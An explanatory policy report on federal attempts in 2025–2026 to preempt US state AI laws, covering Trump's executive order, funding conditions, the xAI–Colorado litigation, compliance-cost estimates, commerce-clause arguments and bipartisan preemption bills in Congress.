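| The Justice Department creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | The department created it on 9 January |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | It had not published the list by 24 April |
| The Commerce Department makes states with listed laws ineligible for leftover BEAD money | 11 March 2026 | It issued a partial notice in September, and states were still waiting for more at the end of that month |
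| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal law overrides state laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | It proposed a statement on 1 July |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | The deadline depended on the list |
| Sacks and Kratsios recommend a law to Congress | None | The White House published a framework on 20 March |

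#### Lawsuits

The task force can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason. Bullock expected it to find little to challenge. Few federal AI regulations existed for a state law to conflict with, and a company harmed by such a conflict could sue without the government's help.

#### Money

Bullock thought the funding conditions had the most potential to change what states do. The order covers "non-deployment" money, the part of each state's BEAD grant not needed to build networks. Estimates put the total at more than $21 billion, about 42 times the new money in Cruz's summer proposal. Unlike that proposal, the order does not let states avoid the condition by turning down a new grant.

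Agencies must also review their other discretionary grants, and can consider requiring states to promise not to enforce their AI laws while they receive a grant. Discretionary grants to state and local governments total more than $250 billion a year, though Bullock expected that agencies could not attach this condition to most of them.

It is uncertain whether the Commerce Department can lawfully withhold BEAD money. Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not mention AI laws. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down a similar attempt to make transport grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But the department's BEAD decisions are harder to challenge, because the program's statute normally lets courts overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that limit by arguing that the department had no authority to impose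 the condition.

#### The FCC and the FTC

A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power. Congress gave the FCC authority over telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, called an attempt to use the FCC's statute to override state AI laws "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

The FTC has authority over AI companies that deceive customers. The order's theory is that a state law against discriminatory algorithms can force a model to give false answers and so deceive users. Bullock found this implausible for Colorado's law, the only one criticised in the order. That law covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, and it required companies to disclose a lot about their systems, which makes deception less likely. A policy statement also cannot override a state law by itself,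 although a company could cite it in court.

#### What section 8(b) protects

Section 8 asks for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws. Section 8(b) tells Sacks and Kratsios not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety;
- AI computing and data-centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permitting;
- the state government's own purchase and use of AI;
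- other topics that officials may add.

The child-safety exception addresses the objection over which Cruz lost Blackburn's support. The infrastructure exception still lets states refuse data centres or charge them more for power.

Section 8(b) limits only the recommendation to Congress. It does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of a state's data-centre rules. Some conservative commentators thought officials would leave child-safety laws alone anyway. Bullock pointed out that officials would find it hard to do this consistently, because a state could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes as measures to protect children.

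### What the order achieved

By 24 April 2026, the Commerce Department and the FTC had missed all three of the order's March deadlines, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, said it needed more time to review comments on the broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026).

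Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had warned NTIA in a letter that executive orders "do not supersede federal law" and predicted years of lawsuits (Community Networks, *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*). In September, NTIA issued a partial notice and indicated that more guidance was not imminent (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). Senators were still pressing the agency for answers on the last day of that month (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

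The delay may have discouraged some states from passing AI laws, since none could be sure it would keep its funding. But it did not stop the states that mattered most to frontier developers. New York enacted RAISE after Trump signed the order, and Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill in 2026.

The administration had more success against Colorado. The state's law required companies to prevent algorithms from discriminating in areas such as mortgage lending, university admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios could not establish whether the suit was part of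 the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Polis, a Democrat, had long criticised the original law and had supported federal preemption to get rid of it. Colorado's decision to weaken its law is therefore weak evidence of how California or New York would respond to a suit.

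Seven weeks after Colorado replaced the law that inspired the FTC's statement, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on the statement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that no court had ruled on the FTC's theory by late November 2026.

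### Do developers face a patchwork of state laws?

The main argument for preemption is that companies cannot comply with 50 different sets of rules. Supporters can cite the 145 AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025, according to a count by the research firm MultiState cited by S&P Global. But an AI-related law does not necessarily place any duty on companies that train models. A ban on sexual deepfakes, for instance, mainly binds the people who make or share them.

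Far fewer laws target frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists five state laws that Trahan's office said in June 2026 would be affected by her draft bill with Obernolte. Two are California laws on disclosing training data and marking AI-generated content. The other three are the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's and New York's safety laws are so similar that a developer could meet the main duties of both by writing one detailed safety plan and reporting every incident within 72 hours.

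As a rough estimate, if each state's frontier law required ten full-time staff at $350,000 each, IFP's figure for a technical employee, complying with three such laws would cost $10.5 million a year. That is 2.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. The true figure is probably lower, because the same staff could do most of the work for all three states. Bullock notes that every frontier developer already writes and publishes the kind of safety protocols SB 53 requires.

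If all 50 states passed laws that each required a separate team, the cost would be $175 million, or 35 percent of that company's revenue. The patchwork argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about the future than as a description of 2025. Congress could reasonably act before the problem becomes serious, but it did not have to rush and leave developers with no rules at all.

Besides taking staff time, complying with state AI laws may expose trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued California over its training data law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in a complaint quoted by Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). If a disclosure reveals something valuable to competitors, one state's law is enough to harm the company, regardless of how many other states have similar laws.

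Kratsios told the House in January 2026 that the administration wanted to spare startups from complying with many states' rules. The frontier laws already largely exempt startups through their compute and revenue thresholds. Startups have a stronger complaint about laws like Colorado's original one, which applied to ordinary businesses that used AI in lending or hiring.

### Can one state regulate a national product?

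States argue that they are only protecting their own residents, as they do when they regulate cars or food. Trump's order claims that some state AI laws apply beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate.

The states have the better legal argument. In 2023 the Supreme Court let stand California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the farms were in other states. The court held that a state law generally violates the Constitution's limits on state regulation of interstate commerce only if it deliberately favours local businesses over out-of-state ones. SB 53 and RAISE apply equally to developers wherever they are based.

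Supporters of preemption rely on a 1970 case about an Arizona rule that required cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. The decision allows courts to strike down a state law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that RAISE would fail this test because it was unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock thought judges would leave that judgement to New York's legislature, and noted that the 1970 decision treated safety laws as a traditional matter for states.

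The practical argument is more evenly balanced. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a state rule about training affects users everywhere, including people who cannot vote in that state. This does little harm when the rule only requires disclosure, since a safety report published for California is just as useful to a reader in Texas. RAISE's original ban on unreasonably dangerous models would have been different, because a developer that changed or abandoned a model to satisfy New York would have done so for customers in every state.

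At the January hearing, Obernolte called for a federal "lane" for interstate commerce and a state one for everything else, Roll Call reported. This division is sensible because states can regulate how a local bank or school uses AI without affecting anyone else's model. But it works only if Congress passes laws covering the federal part. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected to stopping the states from protecting people while Congress did nothing.

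### From a ban to a bargain

In its framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It also asked for protections for children, rules on digital copies of people's voices and faces, sandboxes like the one Cruz had proposed, and a law to enforce the ratepayer pledge. These requests addressed concerns held by Blackburn and by senators worried about power bills. But the framework was four pages long and not attached to any bill. In it, the White House also told states not to hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their products. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* predicted that Congress would find it very hard to pass anything similar. The same day, dozens of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December order.

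On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan made a more specific offer in a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how AI is used. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks much like those in California and New York. The draft also covered incident reports, whistleblowers and independent checks on developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

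The federal version had tougher enforcement than the state laws. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, ten times RAISE's maximum for a repeat violation. The three-year limit also gave Congress a reason to revisit the subject, and states would have regained their powers if it did not.

The draft still drew opposition from industry, civil-society groups and labour unions, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a national maximum. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state opposing preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it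 preempts".

Steinhauser's test is a good one, and the draft came much closer to passing it than anything in 2025. It would have kept most of what SB 53 and RAISE require. But states would have lost the ability to respond to new dangers in how companies build models for three years, which is a long time in AI. LawAI favoured amending the draft. It argued that the government had recently improvised a response to a frontier model, with doubtful legal authority and no due process for the company, so waiting for a better bill also had drawbacks.

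Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, concluded that preemption would need bipartisan compromise and might fail even with it (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The sponsors narrowed their offer again in July. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have preempted only new state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. States would have kept their general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI.

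General laws can matter as much as AI laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The state accused the company of creating a "public nuisance" and making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Such claims do not need an AI law, but the broad 2025 moratorium might have led to years of argument over whether a state could bring them, whereas the July bill would have expressly preserved general laws.

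By December 2026 the terms had moved further in the states' favour. Trahan's revised bill proposes "floor preemption", under which federal rules override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This would guarantee a minimum standard in every state, including the many with no frontier law. It would do little for a developer that wants a single set of rules, because any state could still add to them.

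Courts or officials would also have to decide which laws are more protective. Deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but it is harder to compare a federal requirement for an annual audit with a state requirement for public test results. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by letting states add duties on any subject unless a developer cannot comply with both laws.
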